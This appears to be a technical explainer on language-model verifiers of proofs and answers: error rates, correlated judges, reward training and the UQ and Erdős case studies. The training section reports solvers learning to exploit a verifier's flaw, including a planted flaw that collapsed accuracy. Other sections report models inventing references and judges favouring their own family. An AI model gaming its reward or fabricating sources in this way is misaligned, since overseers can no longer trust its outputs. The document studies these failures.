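| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 (−0.7) | 0.66 (−0.6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 (+1.3) | 0.63 (+0.3) |
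| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 (+1.9) | 0.57 (−1.0) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 (+2.2) | 0.35 (+0.2) |

The average relative gain is 26.4%, but the best grader didn't improve. The other three had given scores that were far too high, and MABGrader corrected most of this, though it made Qwen's scores too low. Perhaps having to argue for a 2 as well as a 7 makes a model check for faults it would otherwise overlook. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the sample is small.

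MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because both the justifications and the ratings refer to them. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a model might first outline the expected proof, but they haven't tried it.

### Learning whom to trust from agreement

Different models may notice different flaws, so another approach is to combine their verdicts. If some models are much better verifiers than others, their verdicts should count for more, but measuring each model's accuracy requires labelled solutions. Weaver, a system from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, estimates the verifiers' reliability mainly from how often they agree. Its main experiments used 33 open reward models and prompted judges to choose among 100 solutions that Llama 3.3 70B had written for each problem.

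Weaver first turns every verifier's output into an accept or a reject. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and uses a small labelled sample to pick the cut-off. It then drops verifiers whose acceptance rates are implausible for the task. For example, if fewer than 20% of the solutions are correct, it drops any verifier that accepts more than 80%.

Next, it estimates each verifier's TPR and FPR. If two verifiers make unrelated errors, the share of solutions they both accept is

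b × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − b) × FPR₁ × FPR₂,

where b is the base rate. Suppose half the solutions are correct and verifiers A, B and C each accept half of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, each pair would jointly accept 25%. Instead, A and B jointly accept 34%, while A and C, and B and C, jointly accept 28%. The only rates that fit, if the verifiers are better than chance, are a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% for A and B, and 60% and 40% for C. With 33 verifiers, no set of rates fits every pair exactly, so Weaver searches for the closest fit.

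Finally, Weaver combines the verdicts with the odds calculation from earlier. An acceptance from A or B multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 4, and a rejection divides them by 4. For C, the factor is 1.5. If A and B accept and C rejects, the probability that the solution is correct is 91%. If A and C accept and B rejects, it is 60%. A majority vote would treat these two cases alike. Weaver picks the solution with the highest probability.

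| Method | Average accuracy on four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common answer of 100 | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% | 81.0% |

These are large gains, and the average slightly exceeds the 86.7% that OpenAI's o3-mini scored with one attempt per question. The weighting accounts for only part of the gains. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Weaver beat a plain average of the same verifiers by 2.4 to 10.1 points. Dropping verifiers with extreme acceptance rates also helped, raising Weaver's score on GPQA Diamond from 52.0% to 72.7%.

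The labelled sample needs to cover only about 1% of the problems, often five to ten. On benchmarks like these, the answer to one problem is enough to label all 100 of its solutions. With proofs, an expert would have to read each one, so even ten problems could mean reading 1,000 proofs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that Weaver performed poorly on a set of olympiad-style problems where very few of the solutions were correct, as is usual with hard problems.

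### When verifiers share their mistakes

Weaver's estimates depend on *conditional independence*, which means that among correct solutions, one verifier's verdict gives no information about another's, and the same holds among incorrect ones. Suppose A is a poor verifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, B is an exact copy of A, and C is a good verifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. The method counts agreement as evidence of accuracy, and A and B always agree, so it estimates that they never err and that C has a TPR of 56% and an FPR of 44%. Real verifiers are never exact copies, but shared mistakes bias the estimates in the same direction.

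Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far language models share their mistakes. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items each model got wrong and calculated the average correlation φ between two models' errors. The number of *effective votes* in a panel of k judges is then

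k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges have nine effective votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0) and one if they always err together (φ = 1). The measured correlation was 0.39, which gives five judges 2.0 effective votes and nine judges 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other sets of tasks, including a choice between two chatbot responses, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though someone without labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

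Models from different developers still made correlated errors. The correlation was about 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. There is some support for choosing a verifier from a different model family than the solver, but a panel of judges from different developers may be much less diverse than it looks. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

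More sophisticated voting methods also helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and a classic method that, like Weaver, infers error rates from agreement. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. *CARE* (2026) instead models the causes of shared errors, such as a bias toward long answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) also models the dependence between judges, because ignoring it can produce confident but wrong predictions. Gupta and Joshi regard the evidence on such corrections as mixed.

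Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous sentences, where nine models can share a reasonable reading that most annotators rejected. But on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. A more serious limitation is that the study included no proofs. Weaver's verifiers seem to have been more varied. The average correlation between their scores was only about 0.03, which may help explain why combining them worked so well. Even so, the gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers. They attribute this to shared biases on hard examples.

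The two projects found similar accuracy when verifiers strongly agreed. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In *Weaver*, a summary of their project, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report 91% accuracy on GPQA Diamond when at least 20 verifiers agreed and 48% when they were evenly split.

This makes a unanimous panel much weaker evidence that a solution is correct. Suppose one solution in ten is correct and each judge has the error rates of the earlier example, where an acceptance triples the odds. Nine independent acceptances would raise the probability of correctness from 10% to over 99.9%, while two would raise it to 50%. Effective votes are only a rough guide here, but 50% is the safer figure to plan around.

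Disagreement between judges is still informative. When Kohli's judges were not unanimous, the majority was right only 63% of the time. On average, a judge got about 32% of the items wrong, but all nine were wrong on only 5%. So for most of a judge's mistakes, at least one other judge was right but often outvoted. A rule that gives weight to single objections can use that information, but it will also reject more correct solutions.

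### What the extra verdicts cost

Huang and colleagues measured the cost of checking one proof with different methods.

| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 78% | 6 seconds | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve checks | 87% | 79 seconds | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, three rounds | 85% | 15 seconds | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One check | 52% | 13 seconds | $0.001 |
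| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Twelve checks | 77% | 127 seconds | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, three rounds | 79% | 31 seconds | $0.005 |

With GPT-5-mini, the progressive scheme gets most of the benefit of twelve checks at a fifth of the cost. Qwen gets slightly more than the full benefit at less than a third of the cost, and the scheme makes it as good as a single check by GPT-5-mini for slightly less money. GPT-5-mini may still be better value, because its objections are much more likely to be worth reading.

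These amounts are tiny compared with the cost of an expert's time. At the rates measured on IMO-GradingBench, a batch of 1,000 proofs with 100 correct ones would cost about $6 to check once and $14 to check progressively. For the extra $8, progressive checking would reject about 140 more incorrect proofs before they reached the experts, but also about 7 more correct ones.

MABGrader's 16 ratings take roughly as much computation as 16 ordinary runs, and the eight justifications appear to add to that. Weaver needs more because dozens of models have to read every solution. To reduce the computation, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from the problem and the solution. On GPQA Diamond, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy. They report a 99.97% reduction in computation, but their totals for each problem, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs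 (quintillions of arithmetic operations), imply about 97%. The small model learns from Weaver's output, so it will also learn any mistakes that Weaver's verifiers share.

Any of these methods costs less if cheap checks run first, as in the staged pipeline of UQ, a project on unsolved questions. If a solution must pass every check, the order of the checks doesn't affect which solutions survive, so the checks that reject the most solutions per dollar should go first.

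Running the verifier five or ten times on the labelled set and counting the objections to each solution helps to decide whether more runs are worth paying for. The counts give the TPR and FPR for each rule for rejecting a solution, from one objection to a majority. They also show how many incorrect solutions drew no objection. If that number stops falling after a few runs, the money would be better spent on a different prompt, smaller chunks or another model.

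## Acting on verdicts: selecting, escalating and training

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what happens next. If the solver automatically generates another solution after each rejection, a false rejection wastes a little computing time, but if experts never see the rejected solutions, a false rejection can discard the only correct one.

### Sampling until the verifier accepts

Suppose a program keeps asking a solver for solutions to one problem and stops at the first one that the verifier accepts. If each solution is correct with probability p, every draw ends in one of three ways:

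- The solution is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability p × TPR.
- The solution is incorrect and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p) × FPR.
- The verifier rejects the solution, and the program draws again.

A rejection puts the program back where it started, so earlier rejections don't affect the odds on the solution that the verifier finally accepts. That solution is correct with probability

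p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

This is the precision formula with p as the base rate, and it doesn't include the number of samples. More samples increase the chance that the verifier accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted solution is correct.

If the program is limited to N draws, the probability that it returns a correct solution is precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a single draw. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this formula and extends it to several solvers. The table applies it to a verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%.

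| | Easy problem (p = 50%) | Hard problem (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted solution is correct | 75% | 2.9% |
| Average draws until acceptance | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Program ends with a correct solution, at most 5 draws | 74% | 2.5% |
| Program ends with a correct solution, at most 100 draws | 75% | 2.9% |
| 100 draws would include a correct solution | Over 99.9% | 63% |

On the hard problem, the solver would probably write a correct solution within 100 attempts, but the program almost never makes that many. It usually stops with a wrong solution after three or four attempts.

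*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test suites to check which programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote incorrect programs that passed the unit tests. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on its first attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match GPT-4o.

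Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned one point, an incorrect one that passed the tests lost a set number of points, and giving up scored zero. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For a weak model, it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was larger than the reward for a right one.

More attempts can hurt because the problems that need them tend to be hard. Suppose half the problems are like the easy one in the table and half are like the hard one. A solution that the verifier accepts on the first draw is correct 51% of the time. This falls to 41% on the second draw and 23% on the fourth, because most of the problems without an accepted solution by then are hard. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the program should try each problem once and give up if the verifier rejects the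 solution.

The same mixture shows that precision measured on a batch can overstate the precision of repeated sampling. Checking one solution to each problem gives a precision of 51%. Sampling solutions to every problem until the verifier accepts one gives 39%, because every hard problem then ends with an accepted answer too.

False rejections matter less here, since they normally lead only to another draw. But a verifier may reject every correct solution to a problem, for instance because its own answer is wrong. In that case, further draws can only end in a false acceptance.

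### Raising the limit with a stricter cut-off

If the verifier gives scores, the user can raise the limit by accepting only high-scoring solutions. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible cut-off gives the verifier's *ROC curve*. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that, on a given problem, the accuracy of sampling until acceptance depends only on p and this curve. Suppose a strict cut-off gives a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 1%. On the hard problem, the accepted solution is correct 23% of the time instead of 2.9%, but the program needs 78 draws on average instead of 3.3.

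As the cut-off gets stricter still, the accuracy approaches

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p),

where m is the slope of the curve at an FPR of zero, or roughly TPR/FPR for the strictest cut-offs. If some cut-off accepts correct solutions but never an incorrect one, the limit is 100%. Drawing a fixed number of solutions and taking the one with the highest score leads to the same limit, though Dorner and colleagues show that it generally needs more computing for the same accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also takes into account how well the solver's samples cover the good solutions.

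Prompted judges often can't be strict enough, because their grades cluster at the top of the scale. Suppose a verifier gives full marks to 60% of correct solutions and 25% of incorrect ones. With enough samples, picking the highest-graded solution means picking at random among those with full marks. On the hard problem, only 2.4% of those are correct.

A trial with few samples won't reveal the limit. Dorner and colleagues proved that results with few samples generally can't predict results with many, because the two depend on opposite ends of the ROC curve. Iyengar shows that false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most the number of samples times the false positive rate. With five samples and a false positive rate of 1%, that is at most 5 percentage points, so the verifier will look almost perfect.

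Running the verifier more times on each solution and taking a majority vote can also lower the limit, if the vote multiplies the FPR by more than the TPR. In the previous section's example, a majority vote over five runs multiplied the FPR by 1.14 and the TPR by 1.05, so precision fell. Iyengar found the same with real judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but not on the science questions of GPQA. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

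Iyengar's planning tool, SPLIT, uses a small labelled trial to divide a budget between solvers, samples and verification. Its allocations were within 0.8 percentage points of the best in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

### When to pay for a strong check

A strong check gives the user a third option besides accepting and rejecting. Kiyani and colleagues work out when to use it if the weak verifier's score w is calibrated, so that w is the solution's chance of being correct. Suppose a strong check costs 1 unit, accepting an incorrect solution costs 10, and rejecting a correct one costs 4. The expected costs are then

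- 10 × (1 − w) for accepting,
- 4 × w for rejecting, and
- 1 for a strong check.

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when the score is above 0.9, rejecting does when it is below 0.25, and running the strong check does in between. Different losses would move the two thresholds but keep this pattern, unless the loss assigned to a check is too high. In this example, the middle zone would disappear if that loss exceeded about 2.9 units.

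A calibrated verifier saves checks when its scores are near 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call *sharpness*. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a calibrated verifier may give every solution the same uncertain score.

Since real scores are often badly calibrated, their algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, learns the thresholds as it goes. The user sets two targets, such as accepting at most 5% of incorrect solutions without a check and rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. Whenever a strong check finds an incorrect solution, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the solution scored above it, and lowers the threshold by a much smaller amount if the solution scored below it. The two movements balance when 5% of incorrect solutions score above the threshold. The lower threshold works the same way with correct solutions.

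The algorithm also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong check. Without these spot checks, it would never detect a verifier that started giving every solution a high score.

The guarantee holds for any verifier and any sequence of problems, but it has a margin that shrinks slowly. Suppose the algorithm has seen 1,000 incorrect solutions, spot-checks 10% of confident cases and moves its thresholds with a step size of 0.05. At 90% confidence, the guarantee still allows the error rate to exceed its target by about 32 percentage points. In practice, error rates on mathematics problems were 4.3–5.3% when the target was 5%. Both the guarantee and these results are averages, so errors could be more common on the hardest problems.

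The next table shows the savings on small Sudoku puzzles, where the weak verifier scored every digit that the solver placed.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both error targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less sharp. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking every solution reached 63.5% with 2.8. Neither test used experts. The strong check for Sudoku was a program, and for mathematics it was GPT-4o given the correct answer. Nearly half of the solutions to the hardest problems were correct, so the task was very different from searching for rare correct proofs.

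Accepting a proof of an unsolved problem without a strong check rarely makes sense. If announcing a false proof is 1,000 times as bad as having an expert read it, the upper threshold is 0.999, and none of the verifiers described so far could justify that much confidence. The verifier is therefore useful only for deciding whether to reject the proof or send it to an expert.

### Spending a limited amount of expert time

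Nie and colleagues designed a verifier for this situation. Their goal, *one-sided verification*, is to reject as many incorrect solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of correct ones, such as 5%. They measure the experts' workload as the number of solutions experts read for each correct one that gets through, which is one divided by the precision.

The OSVerify system first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts of it, always with the full text in view. A second prompt then asks the model to judge each suspected error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" judgements for any one suspected error, and the system rejects the solution if that score is high enough.

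This division of labour assumes that a specific complaint is easier to test than to find. On research-level solutions, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.90 when it judged suspected errors and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions. The second prompt also removes petty objections. With 16 checks per solution, the pessimistic rule from the previous section rejected too many correct solutions to meet a 5% limit on either the Putnam or the research-level set.

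Suppose a solver has written 1,000 solutions to hard problems, 10 of them correct, and experts have time to read 200. The table uses the TNRs that Nie and colleagues measured with gpt-oss-120b on research-level solutions, and assumes that each filter rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| Filter | TNR | Solutions that pass | Correct solutions among the 200 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,000 | 2.0 |
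| Voting with 16 checks | 35.9% | 644 | 2.9 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 425 | 4.5 |
| OSVerify with extra training for its second stage | 62.3% | 383 | 5.0 |

The best filter more than doubles what the experts find, but they still miss half of the correct solutions because they run out of time. A 5% limit on false rejections may therefore be too strict. On the Putnam set, relaxing the limit from 5% to 10% raised the TNR of GPT-5-mini's votes from 58.1% to 75.4%. At those rates, the experts would find about 7.1 correct solutions in 200 readings instead of 4.5, even though the verifier would discard more of the correct solutions. The experts could also start with the solutions that drew the weakest objections.

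These TNRs are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same solutions they used to measure the TNR. In a more realistic test, they chose the cut-off using 100 other correct Putnam solutions. To be 90% confident that the verifier would reject at most 5% of correct solutions, they could let it reject only one of the 100. On the test set, OSVerify rejected 2 of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 incorrect ones. Plain voting needed such a high cut-off that it rejected nothing. Setting the cut-off this way requires only correct solutions, which are easier to collect for solved problems than for open ones.

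Experts also spend time on more than checking proofs. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team ran a research agent with a built-in verifier on the 700 open Erdős problems mentioned earlier. The verifier passed 212 responses. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these down to 27, which specialists then examined closely.

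The team could mark 200 of the responses as right or wrong. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask. The verifier's precision was therefore about 32% counting all technically correct responses, and 6.5% counting only those that answered the intended question. These figures don't give its TPR, because they cover only responses that it had passed.

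The longest and hardest part of the work was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Many of the misreadings arose because the agent didn't have the definitions listed on the problem website. Supplying them would have taken much less effort than having mathematicians find the misreadings afterwards.

### Using verdicts as training rewards

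In a common form of training, the solver writes a group of solutions to each problem and the verifier gives each a mark of 1 or 0. Training then makes solutions with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the effect of the verifier's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the solver can learn to exploit them.

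When a verifier's errors are random, their rates depend only on whether a solution is correct. A correct solution then receives an average mark of TPR and an incorrect one FPR, so the difference between them is J = TPR − FPR, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. If half of a group is correct, a perfect verifier gives an average mark of 0.5, and correct solutions score 0.5 above it. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the average is 0.6, and correct solutions score only 0.3 above it on average. The solver still learns the right thing, but at roughly 60% of the speed. This proportion isn't exact for GRPO, a widely used training method that also divides the marks by their spread.

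Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for GRPO. In their model, incorrect solutions disappear if J is positive and replace the correct ones if it is negative. If J is zero, the solver drifts without improving. They tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards while training a small language model to write Python programs, and the direction of learning changed at J = 0 as predicted. They also predict no progress on a problem that the solver never gets right, since there is no correct solution to reward.

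In theory, as long as J is positive, its size affects only the speed of learning. A real training run has a fixed budget, so slower learning usually means a worse result. In the Python experiment, the final score was 20.8 with clean rewards. With J = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still positive. The Qwen result may overstate its tolerance for noise, because a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21 points on the same benchmark from completely random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that it had already seen the problems.

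False acceptances are far more harmful if the solver can learn to trigger them. Some model judges accept text that contains no solution. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones except those with a certain feature, which it always accepts. If 1% of incorrect solutions have the feature, the FPR is 1% and J is 0.89, which looks excellent. But incorrect solutions with the feature are accepted 100% of the time and correct solutions only 90%, so training on the verdicts makes the feature more common. Once every incorrect solution has it, the FPR is 100% and J is −0.1.

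In work covered by the survey, Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw of this kind in a verifier for arithmetic tasks. A model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound verifier. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it, because the reward was too unreliable.

Some false acceptances are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied ordinary unit tests that miss some bugs and found that they inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a limited group of tasks. Verifier errors that do little harm on average can therefore still reinforce wrong solutions on particular tasks.

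J can also change as the solver improves. With a TPR of 90% and the rejection rates reported earlier, Qwen2.5-72B would have a J of 0.58 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions but only 0.07 on those of the stronger Qwen3-32B. J measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of J at later stages.

Occasional strong checks during training may not be enough to prevent a collapse. Egashira and colleagues had to replace the flawed verifier with a reliable one at every second training step, and even then the model kept using the trigger. Checking a random sample of the solver's latest work requires far fewer strong checks and can at least reveal the problem. If the reward keeps rising while the share of solutions that pass the strong check stays flat or falls, the solver is probably exploiting the verifier.

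### Which error to worry about

| Use of the verdict | Costlier error | Rate to report |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling until acceptance | False acceptance, because a false rejection usually costs only another sample | FPR at the chosen cut-off, with the TPR, separately for hard problems |
| Screening for experts when correct solutions are rare | False rejection, because nobody looks at the solution again | TPR and the number of correct solutions behind it, then the TNR at that cut-off |
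| Accepting some solutions without a strong check | False acceptance, because nothing later will catch it | Share of incorrect solutions accepted unchecked, and how often the strong check is used |
| Training a solver | False acceptance that the solver can learn to trigger | FPR and J on the solver's own recent solutions, measured throughout training |

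## A worked case: screening answers to unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 500 questions with no known answer. They released the questions in August 2025 with weak verifiers to screen the models' answers and a website where experts could check those that passed. They had also tested the verifiers on questions with known answers, and published enough detail to reconstruct the counts.

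The questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Nie, Liu and colleagues began with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites. Filtering by age, views and votes left 33,916. GPT-4o attempted each one, and o4-mini judged whether the question was clear, objective and hard, which left 7,685. Human review produced the final 500, of which 308 came from two mathematics sites. One of the mathematics questions is whether the plane can be divided into two regions so that every disc of radius 1 lies exactly half in each. Another 35 questions came from a science fiction and fantasy site, where people often want to identify a half-remembered story. Some questions may have gone unanswered only because few people tried them.

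The project aimed for few false acceptances, even if that meant more false rejections, because experts have to read every wrong answer that passes. Unsolved questions can also look easy, so models tend to write and approve plausible wrong answers. One-sided verification, described in the previous section, instead gives priority to protecting correct solutions. UQ's choice is easier to defend when the reviewers are volunteers, who may give up if nearly everything they read is wrong, and when later models will attempt the same questions.

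### Three prompts in a row

The verifiers use three main prompts:

- *Correctness*: the model works out at least part of a solution itself and compares the answer with it. It must reject answers that are partial, contain any error, or merely state that the problem is open.
- *Fact and logic check*: the model looks for false claims, wrong numbers and bad reasoning. When unsure, it should lean towards accepting.
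- *Cycle consistency*: the model reads only the answer and guesses what the question was. It then compares its guess with the real question, which should expose answers that have drifted off the topic.

The standard pipeline checks cycle consistency first, then facts and logic, then correctness. At each stage the model gives a verdict and reconsiders it twice, and the answer moves on only if all three verdicts are favourable. An answer therefore needs nine favourable verdicts to pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer about the first overland road from Sweden to Finland passed the first two stages but failed the correctness check. It described a plausible route but dated the road only to the 17th or 18th century and cited no sources.

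### Testing the verifiers on a different exam

The 500 unsolved questions had no answer key, so nobody could measure error rates on them. Nie, Liu and colleagues used Humanity's Last Exam as a substitute because its questions are also hard and varied. They removed the multiple-choice questions, drew 500 of the rest at random, and had five models answer 100 each. Of the 500 answers, 65 were right.

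The published results are percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a plain prompt asking whether the answer was correct, had a TPR of 90.77%, which means it accepted 59 of the 65 correct answers. Its precision was 13.26%, which means 59 of the 445 answers it accepted were correct. The counts for the other rows can be calculated the same way.

| Verifier | Accepted | Right among them | TPR | FPR | TPR/FPR | Accuracy |
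|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 445 | 59 | 91% | 89% | 1.02 | 21.6% |
| o3, plain prompt | 246 | 51 | 78% | 45% | 1.7 | 58.1% |
| o3, standard pipeline | 71 | 22 | 34% | 11% | 3.0 | 81.7% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard pipeline, both must accept | 40 | 16 | 25% | 5.5% | 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | – | 87.0% |

(The figures for o3 alone fit 499 and 496 verdicts, so a few seem to be missing.)

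An acceptance from Claude with the plain prompt was almost no evidence that an answer was right, since it multiplied the odds by only 1.02. An acceptance from the two-model pipeline multiplied them by 4.5.

Rejecting all 500 answers would have been right 435 times, a higher accuracy than any of the 43 verifiers that Nie, Liu and colleagues tried, but it would never find a right answer. The two-model pipeline is still useful to someone who has time to read 40 answers. It accepted 40, of which 16 were right, while 40 chosen at random would include about five right ones. It also rejected 49 right answers.

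The precision of 40% is probably a slight overestimate, because it is the best of 43 results on the same 500 answers. Even ignoring this bias, the 95% Wilson interval for 16 out of 40 runs from 26% to 55%.

Making a verifier stricter helped only up to a point. The o3 pipeline's precision was 24% with one verdict per stage, 31% with three, and 26% with five. Going from three verdicts to five removed about four wrong answers and six right ones. The pattern was the same when repeated runs of the correctness prompt had to be unanimous, with precision falling from 29% for three runs to 26% for five. These drops depend on a few answers and could be chance, but they give no sign that even more strictness would have helped.

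The results depended on the model as well as the procedure. With o3-mini in place of o3, the standard pipeline accepted 385 of the 500 answers, and its precision was only 16%.

Nie, Liu and colleagues also used six verifiers to rank the five models that had written the answers. The rankings varied erratically, and four of the five models came first under at least one verifier. Only the o3 pipeline reproduced the true order. The errors were partly due to bias. With simple prompts, Gemini overrated its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The pipeline removed most of this bias, but on unsolved questions nobody could know which verifier's ranking was right. The project's website therefore ranks models by how many of their answers people have confirmed.

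### What happened on the unsolved questions

Eight models then answered all 500 questions, and the o3 pipeline screened their answers. It accepted 193 of the 4,000 answers, and those 193 covered 144 questions. Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked 91 of the 144 and found right answers to 10. Six of those 10 questions were in mathematics. OpenAI's o3-pro did best, with four right answers.

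That is 11%, compared with a precision of 31% on the exam. The sample may be unrepresentative. Nie, Liu and colleagues warn that it leans towards wrong answers, which are easier to settle than right ones. The share would be 44% if all 53 unchecked questions had a right answer among those that passed, and 7% if none did.

Right answers were also rarer than on the exam. In a smaller test, people read four models' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions, including those the verifier had rejected, and found that only one of the 100 answers was right. The verifier agreed with them on 98 answers, but it would have agreed on 99 by rejecting every answer.

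The acceptance counts show a further problem with the substitute exam. The o3 pipeline accepted 11% of wrong answers on the exam. If that rate had carried over to the unsolved questions, the pipeline would have accepted at least 11% of the answers, even if all of them were wrong. Four of the models answered both sets of questions, and the pipeline accepted only 5% of their answers to the unsolved ones. The correction formula from earlier would then give an impossible estimate, that −28% of these answers were right.

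So the pipeline's error rates must have changed along with the base rate. One possible reason is that many of the unsolved questions call for a proof, and models often produce only partial proofs, which the correctness prompt rejects. An earlier check on Stack Exchange questions had shown accuracy patterns similar to those on the exam, but it used only 30 questions, too few to reveal a shift like this, and all of them had already been answered.

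Many of the wrongly accepted answers cited references that don't exist. The verifier couldn't look them up, because Nie, Liu and colleagues used reasoning models without web search. Other false acceptances broke the prompt's rules. One question was whether there is a faster way to find the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues if their sizes are already known. o4-mini answered with a long explanation that nobody knows of one. The pipeline accepted this, although the correctness prompt forbids accepting an answer that merely reports an open problem.

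A third case depends on what counts as correct. The asker wanted to identify a story about a man who wakes up to find that society has collapsed. o3-pro named Wilson Tucker's *The Year of the Quiet Sun* but invented details about its length and publication, so the reviewers marked the answer wrong. Someone else later posted the same title on Stack Exchange, citing the model's answer, and the asker accepted it.

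Some of the "correct" labels are also tentative. The person who asked one statistics question thought the answer looked correct on a first reading and planned to check the details later. A project co-author also approved the answer but said some of the arguments might contain minor errors.

### Research proofs that models had approved

A few months later, the Google DeepMind team ran its research agent, Aletheia, on the Erdős problems, with the results given in the previous section. Five of the 13 responses that answered the intended question contained a new solution, and the other eight matched or identified results already in the literature. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts searched further. In their view, none of the five would justify a research paper by itself.

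First Proof is a cleaner test. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published, so nobody has to guess what a problem means or whether it has an answer. Aletheia was more selective on the first batch, in February 2026, and released no solution to four of the ten problems (*RMA*, 2026).

OpenAI's own attempts are hard to interpret as a test of self-checking. *First Proof submissions* describes a back-and-forth between OpenAI's model and ChatGPT to verify and format the proofs, but people also picked the best of several attempts at some problems. OpenAI at first thought one attempt was likely correct, but changed its assessment after experts criticised it.

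*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on 39 proofs by four AI systems. The organisers ran this second batch themselves, with about 30 expert referees. At least two referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof.

A proof that needed only minor revisions still passed. The referees counted an error as minor if they would trust an expert in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. This is a practical version of the "competent reader" test for gaps.

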